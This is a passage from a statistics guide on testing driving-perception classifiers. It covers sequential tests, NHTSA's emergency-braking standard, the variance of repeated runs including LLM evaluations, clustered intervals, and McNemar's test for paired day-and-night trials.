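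Teams rarely set out to repeat a test until the classifier passes. They find a plausible fault in the failed run, such as a badly placed dummy or a wrong label, and start again. Discarding invalid trials is fine if the team sets the criteria beforehand and applies them to hits as well as misses. If staff investigate only the misses, the measured miss rate will be too low. Software changed after a failure is a new classifier and should get a new test. But if the changes have no real effect, each new version tested raises the chance of a lucky pass, just as rerunning the test would.

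Extending a test because of its results can also invalidate the stated confidence level. Suppose a team runs 299 trials and sees one miss. One miss in 473 trials would also support the claim, so the team adds 174 trials. If there is a second miss, it extends the test to 628 trials, and if there is a third, to 773. Each of these plans is valid by itself, but the team passes the classifier if any of them succeeds. At a true miss rate of 1%, the chance of a pass is 5.0% after the first stage, 7.6% after the second, 9.3% after the third and 10.7% after the fourth. If the team could keep extending the test forever, it would be certain to pass this classifier eventually, because random variation would push the upper bound on the miss rate below 1% at some point.

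One remedy is to fix a single sample size and look at the result once. Another is to plan the extension in advance and divide the 5% risk between the two looks. With 2.5% for each, the classifier passes if it has no misses in 368 trials. If it has one, the test continues to 555 trials, and the classifier passes if there are no further misses. At a true miss rate of 1%, the total chance of a pass is 3.9%, which is within the 5% limit. The separate plans need 299 and 473 trials, so this plan needs 69 more if it stops at the first look and 82 more if it continues to the second.

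During the Second World War, Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, developed a test that lets the tester check the results after every trial. His *sequential probability ratio test* compares two possible miss rates, a good rate that the tester would be happy with and a bad rate at the limit. After each trial, the tester updates the ratio of the results' probability under the good rate to their probability under the bad rate.

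In this example, the good miss rate is 0.05% and the bad one is 0.1%. The likelihood ratio of the good rate to the bad one starts at 1. Each miss halves it, because a miss is half as likely under the good rate, and each hit raises it by about 0.05% (a factor of 0.9995/0.999). The classifier passes when the ratio reaches 20 and fails when it falls to 1/5. If the true miss rate is 0.1%, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however often the tester checks it, so a pass supports "below 0.1%" at 95% confidence. If the true miss rate is 0.05%, the chance that the classifier wrongly fails is at most 1 in 5.

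A classifier with no misses passes after 5,987 trials, and each miss adds about 1,386 to the number required. Three misses within the first 940 or so trials end the test with a failure. On average, the test takes about 14,700 trials if the true miss rate is 0.05% and about 8,500 if it is 0.1%, compared with 19,439 for the fixed plan. A single test can still run longer than the fixed plan, so a team with a limited budget should set a maximum in advance and treat reaching it as a failure.

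### Should a car pass on five runs out of seven?

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) faced several of these problems when it wrote a standard for automatic emergency braking. *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (May 2024) set out the standard, FMVSS No. 127, for new cars and light trucks up to 4,536 kg. NHTSA estimated that it would save at least 362 lives a year. In track tests, the vehicle must avoid touching a vehicle ahead at up to 100 km/h, and must avoid a pedestrian dummy in daylight and in darkness. A vehicle fails if it collides, and the collision may or may not begin with a classifier miss.

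The standard requires a vehicle to pass every run that NHTSA makes. Carmakers and their trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, asked for some tolerance. They suggested that a vehicle should pass if it avoids contact on five runs out of seven, as in NHTSA's consumer rating programme, or on three out of five. Another proposal was to pass a vehicle that fails its first run but succeeds on the next three. NHTSA (2024) refused in a reply published that November.

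The Alliance argued that results vary for reasons no manufacturer can control, including the age of the asphalt, worn dummies, headlamp aim, clouds, dust and pollen. It calculated that temperature and other ambient conditions can change the stopping distance by 2.5 to 3 metres on the same surface. The older standard for ordinary brakes, FMVSS No. 135, allows several attempts, and automatic braking adds variation from sensors and perception to that from the brakes.

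The Alliance also cited NHTSA's own research, in which at least one car failed at least one run in every scenario with a vehicle ahead. At 64 km/h and above, fewer than half the cars passed every run. In the pedestrian tests, more than 25% of runs failed even at the lowest speed, 16 km/h, and no car passed every run at 65 km/h in the dark.

NHTSA replied that the brake standard allows repeated stops because test drivers typically needed three or four attempts to get the best out of a car's brakes. In the new tests, the car brakes by itself or a robot presses the pedal, so driver error can't affect the result. The agency added that repetition wouldn't solve many of the problems on the Alliance's list. Seven runs with the same track, dummy and headlamp aim share any bias these introduce. The test procedure already limits other factors, such as temperature, rain and fog.

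In response to the poor results, the agency said the cars had not been designed to meet the standard. It expected manufacturers to build in a safety margin, and the law allows it to set standards that force technology to improve. It pointed to tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in which cars approached a stationary vehicle at 70 km/h. The share of cars that avoided hitting it on every run rose from 10% to 56% between the 2023 and 2024 model years.

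The binomial formula shows what each rule would detect. The table gives the chance that a car passes one scenario, assuming independent runs.

| Rule | Car fails 1 run in 20 | Car fails 1 run in 5 | Car fails 1 run in 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 95% | 80% | 50% |
| 5 of 7 | 99.6% | 85% | 23% |
| 3 of 5 | 99.9% | 94% | 50% |
| Three passes after a first failure | 99% | 90% | 56% |
| 7 of 7 | 70% | 21% | 1% |

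Requiring five passes in seven runs would be an easier test than a single run for any car that fails less than about one run in four, and a harder test for a worse car. It would reject very poor systems but usually pass a car that hits the dummy on a fifth of its runs. Requiring seven passes in seven runs is much stricter, but even that result gives a 95% upper bound of 35% on the failure rate. After five passes and two failures, the bound is 66%.

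The difference between the rules grows when a car has to pass many scenarios. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 20 scenarios and a car fails 5% of its runs in each. If it gets one run per scenario, it has a 36% chance of passing all 20. If it has to pass at least five of seven runs in each scenario, the chance is 93%.

NHTSA is right that repeated runs can't remove a bias they all share, but its argument about human drivers is weaker. Results can vary even when the driver doesn't brake, as AAA found with the Accord at night. In NHTSA's own 2023 tests, a car avoided contact on two of five runs behind a braking vehicle at 80 km/h. The carmakers have good evidence that results vary, but their proposed rules would hide many of the failures this variation causes. Showing a failure rate below 10% at 95% confidence, with one failure allowed, would take 46 runs per scenario.

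A plan of that kind requires the regulator to name an acceptable failure rate. The carmakers proposed numbers of runs without naming a rate, and NHTSA holds that hitting a person is unacceptable at any speed. But if a car must pass every run and the number of runs isn't fixed, the test gets harder the more runs the agency chooses to do. The Alliance complained that NHTSA could keep testing a car until it failed once, which is the rerun problem in reverse. A car that fails one run in 1,000 would pass 100 runs in a row about 90% of the time, but 1,000 in a row only 37% of the time.

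The agency declined to set a maximum, calling any specific limit arbitrary. It said it would not count failures caused by wear and did not intend to run endurance tests. This addresses the concern about worn tyres and brakes, but not the concern about chance failures. Announcing a fixed number of runs per scenario in advance would have addressed that concern without excusing any failures.

### The standard's current status

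The requirement to pass every run still stands, but its start date may move. In January 2025, the Alliance asked a federal appeals court to review the standard. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), the court put the case on hold the following month at the government's request, and it was still on hold in April 2026. NHTSA also postponed the November 2024 amendments, which clarified details such as the warning signals, from January to March 2025 (NHTSA, 2025).

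On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed to delay compliance from September 2029 to September 2031 for large manufacturers and from 2030 to 2032 for small ones. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* explains that the technology has not improved as much as the agency expected. In preliminary tests, 2025 model-year cars had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. Two years earlier, NHTSA had cited the pace of improvement as a reason to reject repeated test runs. The other proposed changes concern test-speed tolerances and checks that the system detects its own malfunctions. The agency is also asking for comments and data on unnecessary braking and on whether the standard is practicable.

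*Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (Chase, 2026) objects to the delay on behalf of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, an alliance of safety groups and insurers. Chase calls the delay unnecessary because manufacturers already had more than five years to prepare and about 90% of new cars have some form of automatic braking. But installing automatic braking is much easier than passing these tests. Most of those systems stem from a voluntary commitment, under which a system can qualify by slowing the car by 5 mph in tests at 12 and 25 mph (IIHS, *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment*, 2026). The public has 60 days to comment once the proposal appears in the Federal Register, and the deadline remains September 2029 unless NHTSA adopts the proposal.

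## Repeating a scene or adding new ones

A test of 1,000 trials can consist of 1,000 different scenes or of 20 scenes run 50 times each. The second usually takes less work, because the team prepares only 20 scenes, but it gives much less information about how the classifier will do in other scenes. The trial counts in the previous section assume independent trials, and 50 runs of one scene are not independent. A classifier that misses a dark-clothed pedestrian in front of a dark hedge will probably miss the same pedestrian on the next run.

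### What repetition does to the variance

Write *b* for the between-scene part of a single trial's variance and *w* for the within-scene part. If testers draw *N* scenes at random and run each one *R* times, the variance of the measured miss rate is

(*b* + *w*/*R*) / *N*.

Extra runs reduce only the within-scene part. Extra scenes reduce both parts.

The two hypothetical classifiers described earlier both have a 10% miss rate, but one always misses in a tenth of scenes and the other misses one run in ten in every scene. In a test of 20 scenes with 50 runs each, the standard error is 6.7 percentage points for the first classifier and 0.9 for the second. The first classifier's standard error would still be 6.7 points with only one run per scene.

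The *intraclass correlation*, ρ = *b*/(*b* + *w*), is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between scenes. It is 1 for the first classifier and 0 for the second. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) notes that ρ depends on both the difficulty of the test items and the consistency of the system. The same classifier can have a ρ near 0 on a set of equally borderline scenes and near 1 on a mix of very easy and very hard ones.

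Dividing the actual variance by the variance that the same number of independent trials would have gives the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (*R* − 1) × ρ.

Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, traces the idea to a 1965 book by Kish on survey sampling, where people from the same neighbourhood tend to give similar answers. The *effective number of trials* is the actual number divided by the design effect:

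effective number = *N* × *R* / (1 + (*R* − 1) × ρ).

At a correlation of 0.744, a value measured for AI models that write code, the design effect of 50 runs per scene is 1 + 49 × 0.744, or 37.5. The 1,000 trials are therefore equivalent to about 27 independent ones. Five runs per scene, or 100 trials in total, would have been equivalent to about 25, so the other 900 add the equivalent of less than two independent trials. Even unlimited repetition can't raise the effective number above *N*/ρ, which is 26.9 here.

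The correlation can also be low. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), a study of errors in the notes an AI agent keeps for itself, tested 36 facts ten times each and found a correlation of 0.077. The design effect was 1.69, so the 360 runs gave about as much information as 213 independent runs. The next table shows how many independent trials 1,000 trials are equivalent to at both correlations and for a deterministic classifier.

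| Arrangement of 1,000 trials | ρ = 0.077 | ρ = 0.744 | ρ = 1 (deterministic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 scenes, 1 run each | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 500 scenes, 2 runs each | 929 | 573 | 500 |
| 100 scenes, 10 runs each | 591 | 130 | 100 |
| 20 scenes, 50 runs each | 210 | 27 | 20 |

If there are no misses in the 20-scene test, the zero-miss formula with *n* = 20 gives a 95% upper bound of about 14%. For a deterministic classifier, it would be wrong to count repeat runs and use *n* = 1,000, which would give 0.3%. If the classifier always missed in 13% of scenes, 20 randomly chosen scenes would include none of those about 6% of the time, and rerunning the same 20 would never reveal the misses.

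The 14% bound is also safe for a classifier that varies between runs, because the first runs of the 20 scenes are 20 independent trials. Using the effective number of 27 would lower the bound to about 11%, but that requires knowing the correlation, which can't be estimated from a test without misses.

### A measurement on 16 AI models

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured both parts of the variance for 16 language models that wrote programs to solve 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a website whose automatic judge accepts or rejects each program. Each model ran five times on each problem with a detailed prompt and five times with a minimal one, for a total of 15,840 runs. Each problem corresponds to a scene, and each rejected program to a miss.

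With the detailed prompt, the median correlation was 0.744, and individual models ranged from 0.59 to 0.95. The medians exclude two models whose settings differed from the others'. On average, a model either passed or failed all five runs on 80% of the problems, so most repetitions gave the same result as the first run.

GPT-4.1 passed 59.6% of its 495 runs on 99 problems with the detailed prompt. Treating these runs as independent gives a 95% interval 8.6 percentage points wide. The interval should be 18.2 points wide when estimating GPT-4.1's pass rate on new problems of the same kind, because a different set of 99 could be easier or harder. It should be 4.1 points wide when estimating the pass rate on these 99 problems alone, because the only uncertainty is then the randomness of the model's answers.

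For the typical model, the pooled interval was about half as wide as it should be for new problems (median ratio 2.05) and about twice as wide as it should be for the fixed set (1.96). In simulations based on three of the models, pooled 95% intervals contained the true rate for new problems only 60% to 72% of the time. When the intervals allowed for the repetition, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models in the ranking were too close to tell apart.

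Zhou and colleagues also calculated the most that repetition could achieve. Compared with one run per problem, unlimited runs would divide the variance by 1 + *w*/*b*, which equals 1/ρ. The median of this factor across models was 1.34, so unlimited repetition would narrow the typical model's interval by 14%, and by 23% for the model that gained most. Doubling the number of problems would narrow every model's interval by about 29%.

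These numbers come from code generation, not driving, and from a single temperature, 0.3. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words. As it approaches zero, the variance within each problem disappears and repetition becomes useless. Most of the problems were also either easy or nearly impossible for a given model, which raises the correlation. The models failed 13% to 69% of their runs, far more than any usable pedestrian classifier would. The correlation may be quite different when misses are rare, so a team testing a vehicle has to measure it for its own classifier.

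### Calculating an interval from repeated runs

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, introduced *clustered standard errors* to the evaluation of AI models from the social sciences. The method treats each group of related trials as one unit. When every scene has the same number of runs, it reduces to

standard error = √(Σ(p̂ₛ − p̂)²) / *N*,

where p̂ₛ is the measured miss rate in scene *s*, p̂ is the overall rate and the sum covers all *N* scenes. The number of runs does not appear in the formula. More runs help only by making each p̂ₛ more precise.

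Trials can be related without being exact repetitions. One of Miller's examples, a reading test called DROP, has several questions about each passage. For Anthropic's models, the clustered standard error on DROP was three times the ordinary one. On another test, MGSM, which has 250 school maths problems, each in ten languages, the ratio was 1.9. This implies a correlation of about 0.28 between scores on versions of the same problem. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library for these calculations and points out that all the library's methods are decades old.

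In an invented test of 20 scenes with 50 runs each, the classifier misses on all 50 runs in one scene, on 25 in another and on none in the other 18. Its miss rate is 75 in 1,000 runs, or 7.5%. The ordinary standard error is 0.8 percentage points and the clustered one is 5.3.

Miller adds 1.96 standard errors on each side, which here gives an interval from −3% to 18%. A clustered standard error doesn't cure the normal curve's problems with rare misses. The Wilson interval works better if the tester replaces the number of trials with the effective number, which requires an estimate of the correlation. Zhou and colleagues estimate the two parts of the variance as

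*w* ≈ average over scenes of p̂ₛ(1 − p̂ₛ) × *R*/(*R* − 1),

*b* ≈ variance of p̂ₛ across scenes − *w*/*R*.

In the invented test, *w* is about 0.013 and *b* is about 0.060, so the correlation is 0.82 and the effective number is about 24. If the estimate of *b* is negative, the tester sets it to zero.

The estimate should use only scenes that contain what the classifier is meant to detect. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) explains why, for models that accept or reject answers. An accurate model accepts nearly all correct answers and rejects nearly all wrong ones, so mixing the two groups makes its repeated decisions look highly correlated even if they vary independently within each group. Mixing scenes with and without pedestrians would have the same effect on a classifier's reports.

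When there are few groups, Anglin also recommends multiplying the effective number of trials by (1.96/*t*)², where *t* is the corresponding value from Student's t-distribution with *N* − 1 degrees of freedom. For 20 scenes the factor is 0.88, which reduces the 24 effective trials to 21. For five scenes it is 0.50.

The *scene-level bootstrap* needs no estimate of the correlation. The software draws 20 scenes at random from the 20 in the test, allowing duplicates, keeps all 50 runs of each scene it draws, and calculates the miss rate. It repeats this a few thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results form the interval. The scene with 50 misses may appear three times in one draw and not at all in the next, so the interval reflects the luck in choosing scenes. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* treats the design effect as a rule of thumb and relies on a bootstrap of this kind when the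 two disagree.

| Method | 95% interval for 75 misses in 20 × 50 runs |
|---|---|
| Wilson, treating all 1,000 runs as independent | 6.0% to 9.3% |
| Clustered standard error with the normal curve | −3% to 18% |
| Scene-level bootstrap | 0% to 20% |
| Wilson with an effective number of 21 | 1.8% to 26% |

The last three methods disagree because only two scenes produced any misses, which is too few for any method to estimate the miss rate well. The bootstrap interval's lower end of 0% is impossible because the classifier has already missed, and the interval's upper end may be too low.

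Anglin tested such methods in simulations of text classifiers with a miss rate of 10%. Each simulated test had 5 to 50 people with about 30 texts each, and the correlation between texts by the same person was about 0.11. Even at this low correlation, an interval that treated all texts as independent contained the true rate only about 65% of the time. With 20 people, an interval closely related to the Wilson interval contained the true rate 93.0% of the time with the effective number and 94.7% with the correction for few groups.

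A bootstrap over people reached 91.7% in the same simulation. Also resampling texts within each person raised this to 94.7%. In both bootstraps, Anglin adds an artificial person with one hit and one miss to keep the interval from collapsing when nearly all results are the same.

All these intervals are approximate. For a safety claim that needs a guaranteed upper bound, the tester can count a scene as missed if any of its runs was a miss, then apply the exact method to the scenes. With 2 of 20 scenes missed, the one-sided 95% upper bound is 28%. This bound is conservative because it treats the scene with 25 misses as a complete failure, but it holds however strongly the runs within a scene are correlated.

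### Choosing the number of runs

If a new scene costs no more than another run, one run per scene is always best. On a track, however, a new scene may need a new layout, new equipment and hours of work. Let *c* be the cost of preparing a scene and *r* the cost of one run. A fixed budget then pays for a number of scenes proportional to 1/(*c* + *R* × *r*), and the variance of the measured miss rate is proportional to

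(*b* + *w*/*R*) × (*c* + *R* × *r*).

Zhou and colleagues give the value of *R* that minimises this product:

best *R* = √((*w*/*b*) × (*c*/*r*)).

The ratio *w*/*b* equals (1 − ρ)/ρ, which is 0.344 at a correlation of 0.744. Since runs come in whole numbers, a second run is then worthwhile only when preparing a scene takes at least six times the resources of a run. The study's five runs would be best if a new problem took about 73 times the resources of a run. However, choosing too many or too few runs often widens the interval only slightly. In one of the study's calculations, using five runs when the best number was about 16 widened it by only 1.3%. Using five when the best number was about 1.6 widened it by 9%.

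Suppose each track layout takes four hours to prepare and each run takes ten minutes. If the correlation between runs of the same layout is 0.744, the best number of runs per layout is 2.9, which rounds to three. In 90 hours, the team can run 20 layouts three times each, equivalent to 24 independent trials, or seven layouts 50 times each, equivalent to nine. At a correlation of 0.077, the best number would be 17 runs per layout.

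A pilot on a single scene can't give the best number, because it contains no information about *b*. In *Lecture Board Readability as an AI-Measurable Predictor of Perceived Teaching Clarity*, Hirschenberger, Segal and Ben Zion (2026) used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a vision-language model, to rate photographs of lecture boards from 1 to 10. They based their choice of number on one photograph, which they ran 5,000 times. The model rated its readability 9 in 4,324 runs and 8 in the other 676.

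The team then drew larger and larger subsets of these runs and plotted how much the results varied between subsets of the same size. The curve fell roughly as one over the square root of the number of runs and looked nearly flat from about 50, so the team chose 50 runs per image. But a curve of this shape keeps falling, and the point where it starts to look flat depends on the scale of the plot.

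Fifty runs estimate this photograph's average readability score with a standard error of about 0.05 points, but they don't estimate the average for other photographs. With an earlier prompt, two boards averaged 7.3 and 4.2 over 500 runs each, and more runs would not remove that difference. The noise also differed between images. When the team ran 32 photographs 150 times each, the standard deviation of the readability score ranged from 0% to 13% of its mean. The main study's 2,645 images gave it variety, which a driving test would lack if it copied the 50 runs but used few scenes.

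### Repeated runs in driving tests

In one test of a driving model, repeated runs of the same scene have a correlation of essentially 1. *SUV* (2026) describes a system that plans a car's path and reports its scores on NAVSIM, a benchmark of recorded driving scenes. The team ran the evaluation six times with the same software and random seed, and the average score was 90.84 out of 100 every time. The scores of the 12,146 individual scenes had a standard deviation of 17.84, so the standard error of the average is 0.16 points whether the team runs the test once or six times. Pooling all the runs as if they were independent would understate it as 0.07.

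Driving simulators often give different results when the same scene is repeated. *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) ran an identical simulation 30 times, and the results differed even without simulated sensor noise. One cause was that the simulator's parts run separately, so small differences in computing time changed the outcome. The other was the mathematical solver that steers the car. *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025) reports that pedestrians in CARLA, a widely used open-source simulator, can move differently even with the same random seed. A single run of a CARLA scene may therefore be unrepresentative. Each scenario took around 13 minutes to run in that study, so repeating a scene leaves less time for new ones.

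In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots Using CCTest*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) ran every test case in CARLA five times. The test cases varied another vehicle's distance from the point where its path meets the tested car's. One system, MILE, got the same result on all five runs of every test case in which it merged onto a main road, and in some of those cases the result was a crash.

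Another system, InterFuser, was less consistent. In one set of tests, it drove at 4 m/s towards a junction with a yield sign while a vehicle with priority approached. When that vehicle started within 15 metres of the crossing point, every run was unsafe or got stuck. When it started 30 metres away or more, every run was safe unless a stationary vehicle blocked the exit. The mixed results all came from starting distances of 20 to 25 metres.

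If each run counts as either safe or not, we can estimate the correlation between repeated runs from the published results. All five runs agreed in 148 of the 165 test cases, and the correlation is about 0.89, so the 825 runs are worth about 180 independent ones. This correlation is higher than the median for the coding models, but it is for a complete driving system on a grid of deliberately critical cases, not a classifier on randomly chosen roads.

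Track tests have too few scenes for a similar estimate. An earlier pedestrian-braking protocol from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) has three scenarios at two speeds each, with five valid runs of every combination, which makes 30 runs but only three scenes. AAA's *Automatic Emergency Braking with Pedestrian Detection* (2019) reports that when the pedestrian stood just after a right-hand curve, no car reduced its impact speed on any of its five runs, so repeating that scene made no difference.

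A test can also have many different images but only one scene. In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026), Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology simulated a car approaching a stop sign in 972 combinations of fog, rain, cloud, sun position and obstruction. This design suits their question, which was what makes detection worse. Fog and low light had the largest effects. But all 972 combinations share one straight road and one sign position, so a tester making a claim about stop signs in general would have to treat them as one group.

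The same applies to photographs from one street or frames from one approach. The group should be the largest unit that the trials share, and the effective number of trials depends mainly on the number of these units in the test.

### When repetition is the right choice

Repeating a scene is the right choice when engineers want to know about that scene in particular. They may want to know whether a software update has fixed a known miss, or how often a car fails a scenario that a regulation prescribes. Each run is then a trial, and the binomial formulas apply directly. If the runs vary independently, 299 runs without a miss support a miss rate below 1% in that scene, but not in any other. A deterministic classifier gives the same result every time it processes a stored image, so one run is enough.

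Physical variation on a track is another reason to repeat a scene. The Honda Accord in AAA's 2025 test braked for the dummy on three of five night runs, so a single run could have made it look reliable or unable to detect the dummy. IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* describes a test that averages the speed reduction over five runs. Spreading the runs over several days also helps, because runs from one evening share the same temperature, headlamp aim and dummy.

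A vision-language model that draws its words at random can also give different answers to the same scene, but there may be a method that needs fewer runs than repetition. If the model answers "yes" or "no" in its first word, the tester can often read the probability of each word directly. Miller recommends using that probability as the score. This removes the within-scene variance completely, as unlimited repetition would, with only one run.

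Setting the temperature to zero is not a substitute for repeating each scene, unless the car will also run the model at zero temperature. In one of Miller's examples, the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, so the variance is 1/12 between questions and 1/6 within them. At zero temperature the model always gives its more likely answer, which removes the variance within questions but raises the variance between them to 1/4. The variance of the average score is then three times what unlimited repetition would give at the original temperature.

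Finally, a team needs to repeat scenes to measure the correlation, because one run per scene can't separate *b* from *w*. Two or three runs per scene are enough for a rough estimate. When Zhou and colleagues used two or three runs on half their problems to predict the correlation on the other half, the average error was about 0.1. The interval for new scenes doesn't require repeats, since a scene-level bootstrap works with single runs.

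A team that has 1,000 runs and doesn't know how correlated repeated runs of a scene are could run 50 randomly chosen scenes three times each and use the other 850 runs on new scenes. If it then averages the miss rates of all 900 scenes with equal weight, the estimate is as precise as one from at least 900 independent trials, whatever the correlation. Running 20 scenes 50 times each could be equivalent to as few as 20 independent trials.

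## Comparing two conditions with paired trials

If a classifier misses 1% of pedestrians by day and 3% at night, the difference may be due to darkness or to which scenes the test happened to include. Pairing the day and night trials by scene removes much of that uncertainty. The analysis must then compare the results within each pair, but the intervals described so far apply to only one miss rate at a time.

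### The table of pairs

In this invented example, a team renders 600 different scenes in a simulator, each once by day and once at night, with the same pedestrian in the same place both times.

| | Missed at night | Recognised at night | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed by day | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Recognised by day | 15 | 579 | 594 |
| Total | 18 | 582 | 600 |

The miss rate is 18/600, or 3%, at night and 6/600, or 1%, by day. The three scenes that the classifier missed both times add equally to both rates, so they cancel out of the difference:

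(3 + 15)/600 − (3 + 3)/600 = (15 − 3)/600 = 2 percentage points.

The 579 scenes without a miss add nothing to either miss rate. Pairs with the same outcome in both conditions cancel out, so only the 18 discordant pairs can favour one condition over the other. *The paired A–Not A design within signal detection theory* (Düvel and Kopiez, 2022) shows the same cancellation for experiments in which listeners judge matched recordings.

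In the formulas below, *n* is the number of pairs, *h* is the number missed only in the harder condition, and *e* is the number missed only in the easier one. Here *h* is 15 and *e* is 3.

### McNemar's test

If darkness made no difference to the miss rate, each discordant pair would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The psychologist Quinn McNemar built a test on this idea in 1947. Its exact form gives the probability, or p-value, that *h* + *e* fair tosses would split at least as unevenly as the observed pairs:

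p = 2 × [C(*h* + *e*, 0) + C(*h* + *e*, 1) + … + C(*h* + *e*, *m*)] / 2^(*h* + *e*),

where *m* is the smaller of *h* and *e*. If the two are equal, p is 1. For 15 and 3, the sum is 1 + 18 + 153 + 816 = 988, so p = 2 × 988/262,144, or 0.0075. By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant if p is below 0.05. Five discordant pairs can never reach that level, since even a 5–0 split has a p-value of 0.0625. It takes at least six.

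The p-value doesn't measure the size of the difference in miss rates. A split of 15 to 3 gives a p-value of 0.0075 whether it comes from 600 pairs or 60,000, but the miss rates differ by 2 percentage points with 600 pairs and by 0.02 percentage points with 60,000.

Statisticians disagree about which version of the test to use. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) calculates how often each version wrongly reports a difference, in 9,595 situations with 10 to 100 pairs and no real difference. This error rate should be at most 5%. The exact test's rate averaged 2% and never exceeded 3.7%, but the test's caution also makes it overlook more real differences. The *mid-p* version subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value, which reduces 0.0075 to 0.0044 in the example. Its error rate never exceeded 5%. The large-sample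 version compares (*h* − *e*)/√(*h* + *e*) with the normal curve. Its error rate exceeded 5% in 29% of the situations, but never by more than 0.4 percentage points.

Fagerland and colleagues recommend the mid-p version of McNemar's test and advise against ever reporting the exact one, while Düvel and Kopiez prefer the exact test to the large-sample approximation. Mid-p is the better choice for a team checking whether a condition or a software update has made the classifier worse, because the exact test is conservative and therefore more likely to miss a real deterioration. An exact upper bound on a miss rate is also conservative, but it errs on the safe side by making the classifier look worse than it is.

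### An interval for the difference

The estimated difference in miss rates is *d* = (*h* − *e*)/*n*, and its standard error is

√{[(*h* + *e*)/*n* − *d*²] / *n*}.

In the example, the standard error is 0.7 percentage points, so going 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimated difference gives an interval from 0.6 to 3.4 points. This is the Wald interval again, and it has the same defects.

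Toshiro Tango's interval of 1998 corrects them in the way that Wilson's does for a single rate. For each candidate difference θ, it works out the standard error that the test would have if θ were the true difference, and keeps every θ that satisfies

|*h* − *e* − *n*θ| ≤ 1.96 × √{*n* × [2*q* + θ(1 − θ)]}.

Here *q* is the most likely share of pairs missed only in the easier condition, given θ and the data. *Alternative Confidence Interval Methods Used in the Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives the formula for it:

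*q* = [√(*B*² − 4*AC*) − *B*] / (2*A*),

with *A* = 2*n*, *B* = (2*n* − *h* + *e*)θ − *h* − *e* and *C* = −*e*θ(1 − θ). A computer finds the two values of θ at the ends of the interval. For the 600 pairs, they are 0.7 and 3.6 points. Newcombe's method, which combines the Wilson intervals for the two miss rates and allows for their correlation, gives 0.6 to 3.6. With no discordant pairs in 100, Tango's interval runs from −3.7 to 3.7 points.

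All these formulas need both runs in a pair, so if fog stops a night run, the matching day run has to be dropped too. *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values* (Hengelbrock, Konietschke and colleagues, 2025) describes a regression method that keeps the incomplete pairs and gives narrower intervals when data are missing. The method assumes that the reason a run is missing is unrelated to its result. That assumption fails if a team abandons night runs when the car seems about to hit the dummy.

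### How many pairs to run

The number of pairs depends on the expected difference *d* and on ψ, the expected share of discordant pairs:

*n* = [1.96 × √ψ + 0.84 × √(ψ − *d*²)]² / *d*².

The 1.96 sets a two-sided 5% significance level and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. *Performance of Malnutrition Universal Screening Tool and Patient-Generated Subjective Global Assessment* uses this formula to plan a comparison of two screening tools on the same patients.

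Suppose the team expects the rates in the example, with 2.5% of pairs missed only at night and 0.5% missed only by day. Then ψ is 0.03, *d* is 0.02 and the formula gives 587 pairs, of which about 18 will be discordant. With separate scenes for day and night, the team would need about 768 trials in each condition. Pairing reduces the trials from 1,536 to 1,174 and the scenes from 1,536 to 587.

The formula is an approximation. Calculated directly from the binomial distribution, the power with 587 pairs is 78% for the exact test and 84% for the mid-p test. The exact test needs about 615 pairs to reach 80%. Another approximation, which Düvel and Kopiez attribute to Miettinen, gives about 502 pairs for the same case, which is too few for the exact test. They advise planning for the larger number when formulas disagree.

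Pairing helps only if the same scenes tend to be hard in both conditions. The variance of the estimated difference is

[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) − 2 × (*p*₁₂ − *p*₁*p*₂)] / *n*,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two miss rates and *p*₁₂ is the share of scenes missed in both conditions. If misses by day and at night are unrelated, *p*₁₂ equals *p*₁*p*₂, the last term is zero and the variance is the same as for separate scenes. In the example, *p*₁₂ is 0.5% instead of the 0.03% expected by chance, which reduces the variance by 24%.

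The next table keeps the miss rates at 1% and 3% and changes only the overlap.

| How misses by day relate to misses at night | Missed in both | Discordant pairs | Pairs for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every scene missed by day is also missed at night | 1% | 2% | 391 |
| The worked example | 0.5% | 3% | 587 |
| Unrelated | 0.03% | 3.94% | 771 |

*Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* gives the discordant shares in the first and last rows as the limits for planning. If misses in the two conditions are unrelated, 771 pairs do no better than 768 separate trials in each condition. This could happen if low sun causes the misses by day and headlamp glare causes those at night. Pairing still requires building only about half as many scenes.

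The discordant share is hard to guess before any testing. A team can estimate it from a pilot by having someone count the discordant pairs without revealing which condition did better in each. The team can then use the count to decide how large the test should be. Because the count doesn't show which condition is ahead, it gives nobody a reason to stop early.

### When there is no significant difference

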